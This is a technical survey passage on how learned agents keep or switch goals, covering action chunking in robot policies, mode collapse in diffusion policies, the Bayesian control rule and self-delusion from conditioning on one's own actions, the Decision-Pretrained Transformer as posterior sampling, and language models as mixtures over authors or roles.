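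Most of the experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second, but commitment did matter when the robots acted faster. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, though treating every five actions as one unit improved them significantly. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times per second, so several successive actions in a fast recording belong to one human decision, which a policy breaks up if it samples each action separately.

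Using only the current state also reduces success less in some recent systems. The same team tested π0.5, a robot model that takes images and written instructions, on Libero-10, a set of ten longer tasks. It succeeded 84.0% of the time with one action per observation and 93.8% with observations of random ages. The team's own networks scored 19.8% and 88.5% on those tasks. The team suspects π0.5 did better partly because its developers had removed pauses from the training data.

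### When training keeps only one way

Many robot policies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a sequence of actions in small steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that varying this noise often fails to produce a random choice between different ways of doing a task. Their robot had to turn a T-shaped block by 180°, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They balanced the demonstrations exactly by pairing each one with its mirror image in every training batch, then trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed.

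On average, each network used its preferred direction in 97.6% of trials, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 trials. The preferred direction varied with the seed. A reference model calculated directly from the demonstrations used both directions about equally, so the loss of one direction comes from training, not from diffusion models in general. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the way training pairs each demonstration with unrelated noise, which causes similar noisy inputs to lead to opposite actions. The network then learns a blurred response between those actions, and small chance differences in training make it favor one direction.

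These networks behave consistently from one trial to the next without sampling anything at run time. The even split in the data appears only as variation between training runs, much as the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained with different seeds differed in their color and shape preferences. Assuming that each robot chooses a direction by coin flip gives the right odds for an unknown robot's first trial, but the wrong odds for nearly every later trial, because the robot tends to repeat its choice.

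The collapse may go unnoticed because standard tasks rarely need more than one way of acting. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that representing several ways of acting doesn't explain the success of diffusion policies and related policies on common benchmarks, and that a simple two-step regression policy performs about as well. The collapse matters more when something blocks the robot's learned way of acting. Zhang and colleagues therefore match each demonstration with nearby noise during training, so that each way of acting gets its own region of the noise. On three tasks with two ways of acting each, this made the rarer way 6 to 14.6 times as common.

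### Switching between chunks

A robot that retains several ways of acting can switch between them whenever it starts a new chunk. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a version of π0.5 that plans 50 actions, carries out ten and then plans again from fresh noise. If the new plan approaches an object from the opposite side to the old one, the arm reverses suddenly. On Libero-10, the motion was about twice as jerky at the boundaries between chunks as within them. Some of that jerkiness comes from plans that agree on the direction but start from slightly different positions.

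The simplest remedy is to average the overlapping plans. This gave the smoothest motion of all but cut the success rate from 94.8% to 82.7%, possibly because averaging a plan that passes an object on the left with one that passes it on the right produces a plan that hits it. Lazzati and colleagues saw a milder effect with π0.5 on the same tasks, where averaging gave a success rate of 92.2%. They averaged at most ten predictions for each action, while Zhan and colleagues' version could average up to 50, which may explain part of the difference.

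Other methods, such as RTC and SEAM, steer the new plan toward the unused part of the old one. RTC roughly halved the jerkiness at the boundaries between plans and succeeded in 95.1% of trials, using 22% more computation to generate each plan. SEAM reduced the jerkiness by 28% and succeeded in 95.7% of trials, using only 1% more computation. Each success rate comes from 1,300 trials, so differences of less than one percentage point could be chance. Both methods clearly made the motion smoother, but these tests don't show that switching plans had been causing failures.

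## Whether an agent's own actions are evidence about its goal

A robot trained on several people's demonstrations could avoid mixing their styles by remembering its own moves. After passing one obstacle on the left, it could infer that it is imitating someone who passes on the left, and keep to that style. A robot that uses the history-weighted mixture makes this inference. Some researchers consider the inference a mistake, because the robot chose the move itself.

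An observer should treat another agent's actions as evidence about its goal. For example, someone who sees a stranger in the corridor step left should think it more likely that the stranger is heading for the left end.

The agent itself learns nothing new about the world from stepping left if it chose that step using only what it already knew and a random draw. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) argue that an agent can be surprised by its past observations but not by its own past actions, and conclude that only observations should change its weights.

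That conclusion also requires the weights to describe the world. Weights on where a prize is hidden describe the world, but weights on goals may only record which policy the agent is going to follow.

The two sides update differently on an agent's own actions. One side *conditions* on an action, applying Bayes' rule as if someone else had taken it. The other treats the action as an *intervention*, meaning it was set from outside, so every hypothesis gives it probability 1. The likelihoods then cancel and the weights don't change. In the example where each policy slips 10% of the time, conditioning on a first step left raises the left goal's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, while treating the step as an intervention leaves it at 0.5. An agent that conditions on its actions therefore comes to commit to one goal, while an agent that treats them as interventions keeps resampling its goal with the same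 weights.

### Deriving the Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, start with a designer who has a good policy π_m for each of several environments but doesn't know which one an agent will face. Environment m has probability P(m). The designer wants a single agent that behaves as much as possible like the policy for the environment it faces. Ortega and Braun measure the difference between the agent and that policy by *relative entropy*, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the policy's behavior using the agent's probabilities.

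1. After a history h, give each environment a weight v_m(h). The average gap is the sum of v_m(h) times the relative entropy between specialist m and the agent.
2. Whatever the weights are, the agent with the smallest average gap takes action a with probability Σ v_m(h) π_m(a | h).
3. The weights depend on how probable the history is in each environment. If past actions count as ordinary data, that probability includes a factor for every action and every observation. If they count as interventions, each action's factor is 1 and only the observations matter.

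The second choice gives the *Bayesian control rule*. Its weights after t steps are

v_m = P(m) Π P(o_k | m, h_k, a_k) / Σ P(m′) Π P(o_k | m′, h_k, a_k),

where o_k is the observation that follows action a_k, the products run over the first t steps, and the sum runs over all environments m′. An agent can follow the rule by drawing an environment with these probabilities before every action and taking one action from the matching policy. If none of its observations distinguish the hypotheses, the weights never move.

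Ortega and Braun defend this treatment of actions with the example of a statistician who observes a number from an unknown source and uses her model to simulate another. She wouldn't count her own simulated number as evidence about the source. If she feeds it into the source and gets a response, the response is evidence, but the simulated number still isn't.

An agent can also learn things by intervening that it can't learn by watching. In Ortega and Braun's 2013 paper, a device has a green light and a red light that tend to be on together, and either one might control the other. If the agent only sees that both are on, the two possibilities remain equally likely. If it switches on the green light itself and then finds the red one on, the probability that green controls red rises to 3/5.

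### When the control rule converges

For a finite set of environments, Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's behavior converges to the policy for the true environment under two conditions:

- *Boundedness*: with high probability, the evidence from any set of time steps stays within a fixed distance of its average. Roughly, this means the agent can recover from early mistakes.
- *Consistency*: if the agent couldn't tell a hypothesis from the true one while following the true one's policy, both must eventually recommend the same actions.

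The goals that CoinRun leaves open violate consistency. They recommend different actions when the coin is moved, but no observation can distinguish them, so the agent keeps switching between them. The theorem supports redrawing when the agent is uncertain about its environment, but not when the hypotheses differ only in the agent's goal.

The rule does well when every action brings useful feedback. On simulated slot machines with ten levers, it eventually performed as well as Gittins indices, which took several hours to compute in advance. A simpler agent that usually pulled the best-looking lever and sometimes a random one found the best lever only about 60% of the time.

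Ortega and Braun also describe a case where the rule does badly. One environment gives a reward only after k actions of type A in a row, and the other only after k actions of type B in a row. The agent learns nothing until it happens to repeat one action k times, which takes 2^k − 1 steps on average, or 1,023 when k is 10. They suggest that keeping each draw for several steps might help.

### The prize and the frog

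In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an example of how conditioning can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty and is always right.

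Now suppose the model chooses a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it conditions on that choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

It would have been just as certain about box 2. In fact, it finds the frog half the time. If it treats its choice as an intervention, both arrangements give the choice probability 1, so

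P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2,

where "do" marks the intervention. This is the right answer. The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's position caused it, but the prize had no influence on the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a *self-delusion*.

The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. Whoever opens a box gets only a report of its contents, and the report is correct 75% of the time. The model opens box 1, gets a report of a frog and then chooses again.

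| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of prize in box 1 after choosing it | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same probability after the report of a frog | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of choosing box 1 again | 0.70 | 0.30 |

### Repeating the first choice

Ortega and colleagues ran a longer version with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In two of three sample runs of 20 plays, the conditioning agent settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs with interventions, the agent was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

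The difference arises because an agent that conditions on its own actions multiplies a machine's odds against any other by six when it chooses that machine, but divides them by only three when the machine fails to pay. Playing a machine and getting nothing therefore doubles the agent's odds on that machine.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this repetition *latching*. They report that developers of self-driving systems have seen it in steering, braking and acceleration after giving the learner a record of its past actions. In their test with five options, a latched agent stayed with its first random choice, so it was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Agents that ignored the evidence from their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Small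 changes in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether conditioning worked.

This boundary is easy to calculate when there are two options. Let e be the expert's error rate and o the feedback's error rate, both below 1/2. Once a conditioning agent is nearly certain of the wrong option, each step changes its log odds on that option by f(e) − f(o) on average, where f(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x). Since f falls as x rises, the wrong belief can last forever if the feedback is wrong more often than the expert. If the expert errs 10% of the time, for example, the agent can latch permanently when the feedback errs 11% of the time, but not when it errs 9% of the time. A more reliable expert makes latching more likely because the agent treats its own choices as if they were as reliable as the expert's.

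Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the learner takes its own actions, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what it would have done in the same situation. The learner is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's answer. Because its training histories contain its own uninformed choices, the learner learns not to treat them as evidence of what the expert knows. Recordings of the expert generally can't provide these answers, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the learner chose differently.

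### What the hidden variable governs

Asking what the hidden variable fixes resolves most of the dispute. Suppose the boxes are transparent, with an apple in one and an orange in the other. Half of the recorded people always took the apple, and the others always took the orange. A model that picks the apple and conditions on its choice assigns probability 1 to imitating an apple lover, so it takes apples from then on. This is per-episode sampling, and it implies nothing false about the world, since the model's beliefs about what the boxes contain are correct. The inference about taste isn't false either, because a model that acts only from the mixture had no earlier taste for the inference to contradict.

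In the prize-or-frog game, the hidden variable fixes the expert's choice and also the position of the prize. Conditioning then creates a false belief.

The two cases differ in whether a probability factorizes. Write μ(o_t | h_t, a_t) for the probability of the observation that follows action a_t. If the goal g fixes only the policy, a sequence of actions and observations has probability

[Σ w(g) Π π_g(a_t | h_t)] × Π μ(o_t | h_t, a_t).

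The environment's probabilities are the same for every goal, so they come outside the sum. The equivalence between per-episode sampling and the history-weighted mixture depends on this. If a hidden variable θ fixes both the policy and the facts, the expert's sequences have probability

Σ w(θ) Π π_θ(a_t | h_t) μ_θ(o_t | h_t, a_t),

and nothing comes outside. An agent that draws θ for itself can't reproduce these sequences, because its draw doesn't move the prize. The expert opens box 1 and finds the prize with probability 1/2, and never finds the frog. The agent opens box 1 and finds the prize with probability 1/4, and opens box 1 and finds the frog with probability 1/4.

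The agent's situation contains two hidden variables, the hypothesis it drew and the hypothesis that is true. Its actions are evidence about the draw but not about the truth. A conditioning agent that uses one variable for both mistakes evidence about the draw for evidence about the truth.

In PSRL, the agent stores its sampled model separately from its posterior, which it updates only on what the environment returns. The agent's actions depend on the sampled model and on earlier data, so they provide no further evidence about the true model.

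| Rule | Effect of the agent's own actions | Effect of observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | None | Change the weights at every step | No self-delusion, but no commitment |
| PSRL | None on the posterior; the agent stores its draw | Change the posterior between episodes | No self-delusion, and commitment within each episode |
| Conditioning on everything | Change the weights at every step | Change the weights at every step | Commitment, with self-delusion if the hidden variable also fixes facts |

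Real demonstrations often reflect both habit and knowledge. Suppose the right side of an obstacle is blocked 20% of the time. Demonstrators can see this and always go left when it is blocked, but otherwise half of them go left out of habit. A robot that can't see the blockage goes left by chance. If it conditions on that move, its probability that the right side is blocked rises from 20% to 33%, although it has seen nothing new. It can safely use the move to infer whose habit it is following, but it must not use it to update its beliefs about the blockage. If its camera shows whether the right side is blocked, the move adds no information about the blockage.

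A language model can sometimes make an error by staying consistent with its own earlier text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats the name as established because its own text contains it. A model that happens to start in a formal tone and keeps to it makes no such error.

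### Choices that are evidence about other agents

An agent's own action is sometimes evidence about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Since the copy runs the same procedure, the agent's decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

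Meulemans and colleagues give their agents hypotheses about *universes*, each of which includes the agent and everything around it, and the agents condition on actions as well as observations. This follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that, if you learned you had taken it, would lead you to expect the best outcome. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting. The researchers chose the evidential approach partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current predictive models already estimate conditional probabilities.

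An earlier design, Self-AIXI, has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Its own actions change only its beliefs about its policy, so it can learn what it tends to do without drawing conclusions about the world. This separation is enough to settle whether its actions are evidence about its goal, unless the environment contains agents that are likely to choose the same way it does.

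Conditioning on everything can also give accurate predictions in the long run. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent as it really is. In the prize-or-frog game, the model's hypotheses include only choosers who know where the prize is. Suppose the model also gave a 10% probability to a chooser who picks at random. On its first try, it would still predict the prize with too high a probability, 0.95. But a chooser who knows where the prize is never gets a frog, so after the first frog the model would assign probability 1 to its choices being uninformed.

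### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem with future actions. A model trained on recordings can act as an agent if it predicts what a successful player would do next. In their three-cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

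Suppose all the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond won 1/4 of the time, because they had to choose two more diamonds by chance. Those who started with a heart won 1/2 of the time. Only 1/3 of the winners therefore started with a diamond, and an agent that imitates winners also starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time. It always wins after a diamond, because every winner who started with one played two more. The agent wins 2/3 of its games overall, but it would win all of them if it always started with a diamond.

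The agent chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. Including some experts among the recorded players only partly fixes the problem. If one player in ten always chose diamonds and the rest played at random, the agent would start with a diamond 49% of the time.

The measure of incoherence is the relative entropy between a policy and the same policy conditioned on success, summed over states. It is zero when conditioning on success does not change the policy.

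Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, revised the definition to separate coherence from optimality. They compare a policy with one that favors actions according to how well they turn out when the agent's own policy makes the later choices. In their example, a runner can take a ridge path, which forks to either certain success or a chasm, or a forest path, which succeeds 3/4 of the time. Conditioning random behavior on success gives the ridge a probability of 40%, because a random runner who takes the ridge falls into the chasm half the time. A coherent runner takes into account that it will choose the right fork. If it weights each path in proportion to its chance of success, it takes the ridge 57% of the time. An optimal runner always takes the ridge, so a coherent policy can still be far from optimal.

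Incoherence is different from the erratic behavior that redrawing the goal causes. In the three-cards game, an agent that starts with a diamond never switches to hearts. Its only mistake is to start with a diamond too rarely. The agent that zigzags through the street grid can be erratic without being incoherent, because every route it might take reaches the corner, so conditioning on arrival doesn't change its policy. An agent that redraws its goal in a corridor with exactly enough steps to reach an end has both problems.

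### Retraining on the agent's own actions

Retraining a model on its own games reduces incoherence, because the players in its training data then finish the game the way the agent would. In the three-cards game, starting with a diamond then wins every time, while starting with a heart still wins half the time. Each round of retraining and conditioning on success therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

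| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the original policy gave every action some probability in every state. Karwowski and Douglas prove that no round of retraining lowers the expected return. They also show that when each action has only one possible result, repeated retraining has the same effect as conditioning more and more strongly on reward. In this game, two rounds of conditioning are equivalent to imitating players whose cards would have won twice in a row. They checked their results only in toy environments.

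Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, made it imitate winners, and had it play against random moves. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. In the games where it moved first, measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees that incoherence disappears only in the limit, so the better scores don't show that the model had become more coherent.

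Retraining also corrects self-delusion, as long as the new data include what happened after each choice. In another experiment, a model was trained on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code never changed, and only the experts knew the other five, which varied. The model predicted that the lock would open once it had set the switches, as the lock always had for the experts. Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

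Unlike counterfactual teaching, this needs no expert during retraining, only real outcomes. It also leaves harmless commitment in place. The model that picks apples or oranges produces all-apple and all-orange sequences equally often, and a model retrained on all of them learns to do the same. If the designer keeps only successful sequences, retraining multiplies each goal's weight by its success rate and then rescales the weights. Goals that succeed equally often in training, like "get the coin" and "run to the right", therefore keep the same odds relative to each other.

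## Transformers trained to predict the best action

Recordings of an expert can mislead a learner, because the expert's choices reflect facts that the learner doesn't know. One remedy is to record uninformed behavior instead and have the expert supply only the best actions as labels. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from such data. They describe it as an efficient implementation of posterior sampling and prove a theorem to that effect. However, the theorem covers a different version of the network from the one they tested, and the two versions behave differently in tasks with more than one step.

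Each training example takes four steps to build:

1. Draw a task at random from a prior. In a navigation problem, each task might put the goal in a different place.
2. Record some interactions with the task, for instance by acting at random. This record of states, actions and rewards is the *context*.
3. Pick a *query state*, independently of the task.
4. Label the query state with the best action there for that task.

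A transformer then learns to predict the label from the context and the query state. Suppose a context leaves two goals equally likely, and from the query state one goal requires a step left and the other a step right. Half of the training examples like this have the label "left", so the most accurate prediction is 50% for each direction. In general, a perfectly trained network gives action a the probability

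P(a | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D) π_τ(a | s), where the sum runs over all tasks τ.

Here D is the context, s is the query state and π_τ is the best policy for task τ. If the tasks differ only in their goals, P(τ | D) is a posterior over goals.

In a new task, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through its growing context. When each episode has a single decision, sampling an action from these probabilities is exactly Thompson sampling. On slot machines with five levers, Lee and colleagues found that DPT, which they had not trained to explore, matched Thompson sampling's regret over 500 plays.

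### What the tested version leaves out

In a task with several steps, the tested version samples each action given the current state and a context of earlier episodes. The current episode joins the context only after it ends, so the weights P(τ | D) stay the same throughout an episode, which makes this fixed-weight resampling.

Unlike in the state-weighted mixture, the agent's position doesn't change the weights either, because DPT's query states are independent of the task. With an empty context, a perfectly trained DPT would follow a random walk in the ten-step corridor and reach an end in one episode in 512. If the query states had come from the best policies' paths, the network would have learned the state-weighted mixture, which always reaches an end.

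### The version in the theorem

The version in the theorem has one more input, a list of states, each paired with the best action there for the same task. In training, the states on the list are again independent of the task, so building it requires no extra interaction with the environment. In deployment, the list contains the states the agent has visited in the current episode and the actions it took. The weight of task τ is then proportional to

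P(τ | D) Π π_τ(a_i | s_i), where the product runs over the list.

This is the history-weighted mixture. Lee and colleagues prove that it produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as posterior sampling, assuming the network has learned its training distribution perfectly.

1. Posterior sampling draws a task from P(τ | D) and follows its policy. After some steps, the probability that it drew τ is proportional to the expression above. The environment responds according to the true task, not the drawn one, so its probabilities cancel.
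2. In training, one task's best policy supplied every action on the list. The network's posterior over tasks is therefore proportional to the same expression.
3. Both agents thus have the same probabilities for the next action. Repeating the argument at each step extends the match to the whole episode.

This version also separates evidence about the drawn task from evidence about the true task. During an episode, the weights change in response to the agent's actions but not its rewards. When the episode ends, its record moves into the context, where the rewards count as evidence about the true task but the actions don't. The agent can therefore commit to a goal without the self-delusion seen in the prize-or-frog game.

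Lee and colleagues call the version they tested "a convenient approximation" to the version with the list, and they name the gap between theory and practice as a limitation. Their regret bound for multi-step tasks, taken from PSRL, covers only the version with the list, and they report no experiments with that version.

### Why the recorded actions carry no evidence

The theorem also requires the context data to be *compliant*, meaning that each recorded action depends only on the current state and the record so far, not on the task. The probability of a context under task τ has one factor for each recorded action and one for each outcome. In compliant data, the action factors are the same for every task, so they cancel and only the outcomes affect the posterior.

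Random behavior is compliant, and so is Thompson sampling, because it chooses actions using only what it has observed. Lee and colleagues prove that all compliant sources that can produce the same contexts lead to the same trained network, however skilled the recorded behavior is.

Expert demonstrations aren't compliant. In the earlier example of five slot machines, each play by the expert multiplies that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by six, before the payout is considered. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on data with varying shares of expert play. It behaved more like a cautious method that avoids rarely tried machines, and it did better than the original network on new data of that kind.

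The requirement is easy to violate by accident. In one experiment, the contexts came from reinforcement learning agents that had practiced each task for 1,000 episodes, but each context could hold only 100 steps. The agents' actions in those steps depended on earlier practice outside the context, so they could still reveal something about the goal. The network trained on these contexts performed about as well as the original.

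### Dark Room and Miniworld

Lee and colleagues ran two main sets of multi-step experiments. In one, Dark Room, the agent starts in the corner of a 10 × 10 grid and has 100 steps. It can move in four directions or stay put, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on an unknown goal square. They trained the network on 80 goal squares and tested it on the other 20.

In the offline test, DPT received a fixed context and took the most probable action at each step. The random behavior in the contexts earned an average total reward of 1.1, while DPT averaged 61.5. The maximum for a goal at the average distance from the corner is about 92. When the context included a visit to the goal, DPT walked straight there. This is weak evidence about commitment, because a context that reveals the goal leaves only one goal to pursue.

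Choosing the most probable action wouldn't make an uncertain agent commit to one goal, either. In the training labels, the agent moves to the goal's row first and then along it. If every square is equally likely, half of the possible goals lie above the fifth row and half below the sixth. The agent would climb to the middle and then step back and forth between those two rows until time ran out.

In the online test, the context started empty and the network sampled its actions over 40 episodes. DPT solved the tasks faster on average than Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate the learning progress of another algorithm. RL², a recurrent network trained to adapt within four episodes, had a lower return after those four episodes than DPT had at the end of the test. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the missing list, because both methods differ from DPT in many other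 ways.

Redrawing may even help at first in Dark Room. An agent that keeps one goal walks to the square it drew and waits there, so it visits an average of 10 of the 100 squares in its first episode. An agent that redraws keeps moving and, by a rough calculation, visits about a quarter of the room, so it is more than twice as likely to find the goal. The advantage should reverse once only a few distant squares remain, because the agent that redraws would then keep turning back, although it has 100 steps to cover distances of at most 18. Once an agent has found the goal, the posterior puts all its weight on that square from the next episode on, and the two rules are identical.

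Miniworld should be harder for an agent that samples a new goal at every decision. The agent starts in the middle of a room with a colored box in each corner and has 50 steps to reach the right one, using images and the direction it is facing. The training labels have the agent turn until it faces the right box and then move forward. Near the middle, it can face only one box at a time, so if all four are equally likely, it moves forward at most a quarter of the time and otherwise turns. DPT still learned more efficiently than Algorithm Distillation and RL². But Lee and colleagues report performance after 40 episodes, and an agent could have wasted several early episodes and still found the box by then. Comparing the first few episodes with and without the list would show how much omitting it hurts performance.

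### Later claims of posterior sampling

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, cite the theorem when they say that DPT learns Thompson sampling. In their framework, the network's input includes the whole history so far, including the current episode's rewards. With compliant training data, the observations change the weights but the agent's own actions don't. In a multi-step task, this is the Bayesian control rule, which samples a new goal at every step, whereas the agent in the theorem keeps one goal for the whole episode. This difference doesn't affect their Thompson sampling results, which concern slot machine problems with one decision at a time.

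In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), Dong, He and colleagues describe a trained network as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one task and following its best policy. They say that Lee and colleagues rigorously proved this, but they don't mention the list of earlier states and actions. Their own network receives only the current state and the context, so it has no record of which task it supposedly sampled. It could sample a task for a single action, but it couldn't follow the same task throughout an episode. They tested it with fixed contexts that contained preferences instead of rewards, and they reported total reward, which doesn't show whether the agent changed goals during an episode.

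In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled DPT to 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks, including robot control and driving. Their network turns random noise into an action, so it can choose between two very different actions instead of averaging them. They say this preserves DPT's interpretation as posterior sampling. But the network draws fresh noise for every action, so the noise can't keep it on one goal from one action to the next.

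Another reason their agent may commit to a goal is that it adds each step to its context immediately, so its input includes its own recent actions. The training contexts came from skilled demonstrators with varying amounts of noise added to their actions, so those actions were evidence about the task. A network trained on such data could treat its own actions as a demonstrator's and keep to the goal they suggest. It could also get stuck on a wrong belief about the task, like the slot machine players that kept repeating their first choice. Polubarov and colleagues report only returns. In four of the ten domains, returns on training tasks were close to the demonstrators' from the first episode, which suggests that the agent was rarely uncertain about its goal for long.

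By contrast, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) follows the original design. It describes DPT as posterior sampling over tasks but updates the context only after each episode.

The table shows which rule each design would follow if its network learned the training data perfectly.

| Design | What changes the weights during an episode | Rule |
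|---|---|---|
| DPT as tested | Nothing | Fixed-weight resampling |
| DPT in the theorem | The agent's actions | History-weighted mixture, equivalent to per-episode sampling |
| Lin and colleagues' framework | Observations | Bayesian control rule |
| Vintix II | Actions and observations | Conditioning on everything |

### Tests of trained networks

Real networks don't learn their training data perfectly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested DPT and two variants on three kinds of slot machine problem. They checked two properties that any posterior sampler must have:

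- *Sufficient-statistic invariance*: the action probabilities depend only on the relevant totals, such as how often each lever was played and what it paid in all. Reordering the plays shouldn't matter.
- *The martingale property*: if the network generates its own future actions and rewards, its action probabilities stay the same on average.

All three networks failed every test of the first property. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues tested the second property on the two variants, which also predict rewards. One failed every time, and the other failed in all but two settings. Yet this last variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling on one of the problems. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a network is a posterior sampler.

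The errors behind these results may be small, because each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small systematic differences. The tests of the first property also used unusual contexts, such as plays sorted from the lowest reward to the highest, that would almost never have appeared in training. But a network redesigned to ignore the order of plays still failed when individual rewards changed and each lever's total stayed the same.

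A network that passed both tests might still not keep the same goal throughout an episode. Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler by the probabilities it gives each next action in a given context, and fixed-weight resampling fits that definition. They leave tasks with changing states to future work. None of these 2026 studies measures whether an agent pursues one goal for a whole episode.

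The design of DPT, as tested, largely settles the question because the network has no input that records its earlier actions in the episode. The question is open for agents that have such a record. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model agent whose input contains all earlier episodes and the current one so far, but evaluates it by its regret across episodes. A direct test would give such an agent a context that leaves two goals equally likely, run many episodes, and count how often the second move serves the same goal as the first. If the goals always require opposite moves and the agent makes no mistakes, the rate should be 100% for an agent that keeps its goal and 50% for one that redraws it at every move with fixed probabilities.

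## Whether language models choose a role or goal at the start

The tested version of DPT had no record of its own actions within an episode. A language model does, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). The software draws one at random using these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network's parameters don't change during this process, so apart from tiny rounding differences in the computation, two runs on the same prompt can differ only because of the random draws.

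### Predicting text by many authors

A language model first learns to predict text written by a huge number of people. If it did so perfectly, it would give the next token the probability

P(token | text) = Σ P(author | text) P(token | author, text), where the sum runs over all authors.

This is the history-weighted mixture with authors in place of goals. By the equivalence derived earlier, a perfect predictor that writes one token at a time produces each document with the same probability as a process that picks one author at random and has that author write the whole document. The predictor makes a new draw for every token, but its weights on the authors depend on the text so far, so a text that starts as a recipe usually stays one.

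Real models only approximate this. A network can learn accurate next-token probabilities without storing a probability for each possible author or goal. Companies train their chat models further with reinforcement learning, after which the probabilities no longer describe any population of authors. The software may also sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If one token decides between two roles with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the second role's chance falls to about 6% at a temperature of 0.3 and to zero at a temperature of 0.

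### The twenty-questions argument

The idea that a language model fixes no role in advance comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper describes a game of twenty questions in which the model has to "think of an object" and a person tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and keep it. The model instead produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, so at any point many objects are still possible, and each answer rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues call this a *superposition* of objects. They argue that roles work the same way: the model maintains a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

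The evidence comes from the end of the game, when the player gives up and asks for the object. The model names one that fits all its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Someone who had picked an object at the start would name the same one every time.

In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) built a classroom version of this test and reported a game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the model had answered that its object was man-made, Tufino asked 16 times, always from that same point, whether the object was relatively small. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. The game that continued from a "yes" ended at a lamp, and the one from a "no" ended at a car.

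In a single uninterrupted game, an ideal mixture would look the same as a player who chose at the start. An observer could tell them apart only by returning to an earlier point and continuing from there more than once. This can matter outside games, because several copies of an agent that resume from the same saved conversation could settle on different goals.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models trained only to predict text. They take no position on whether the network represents the possible objects or characters internally.

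### Deferred commitment

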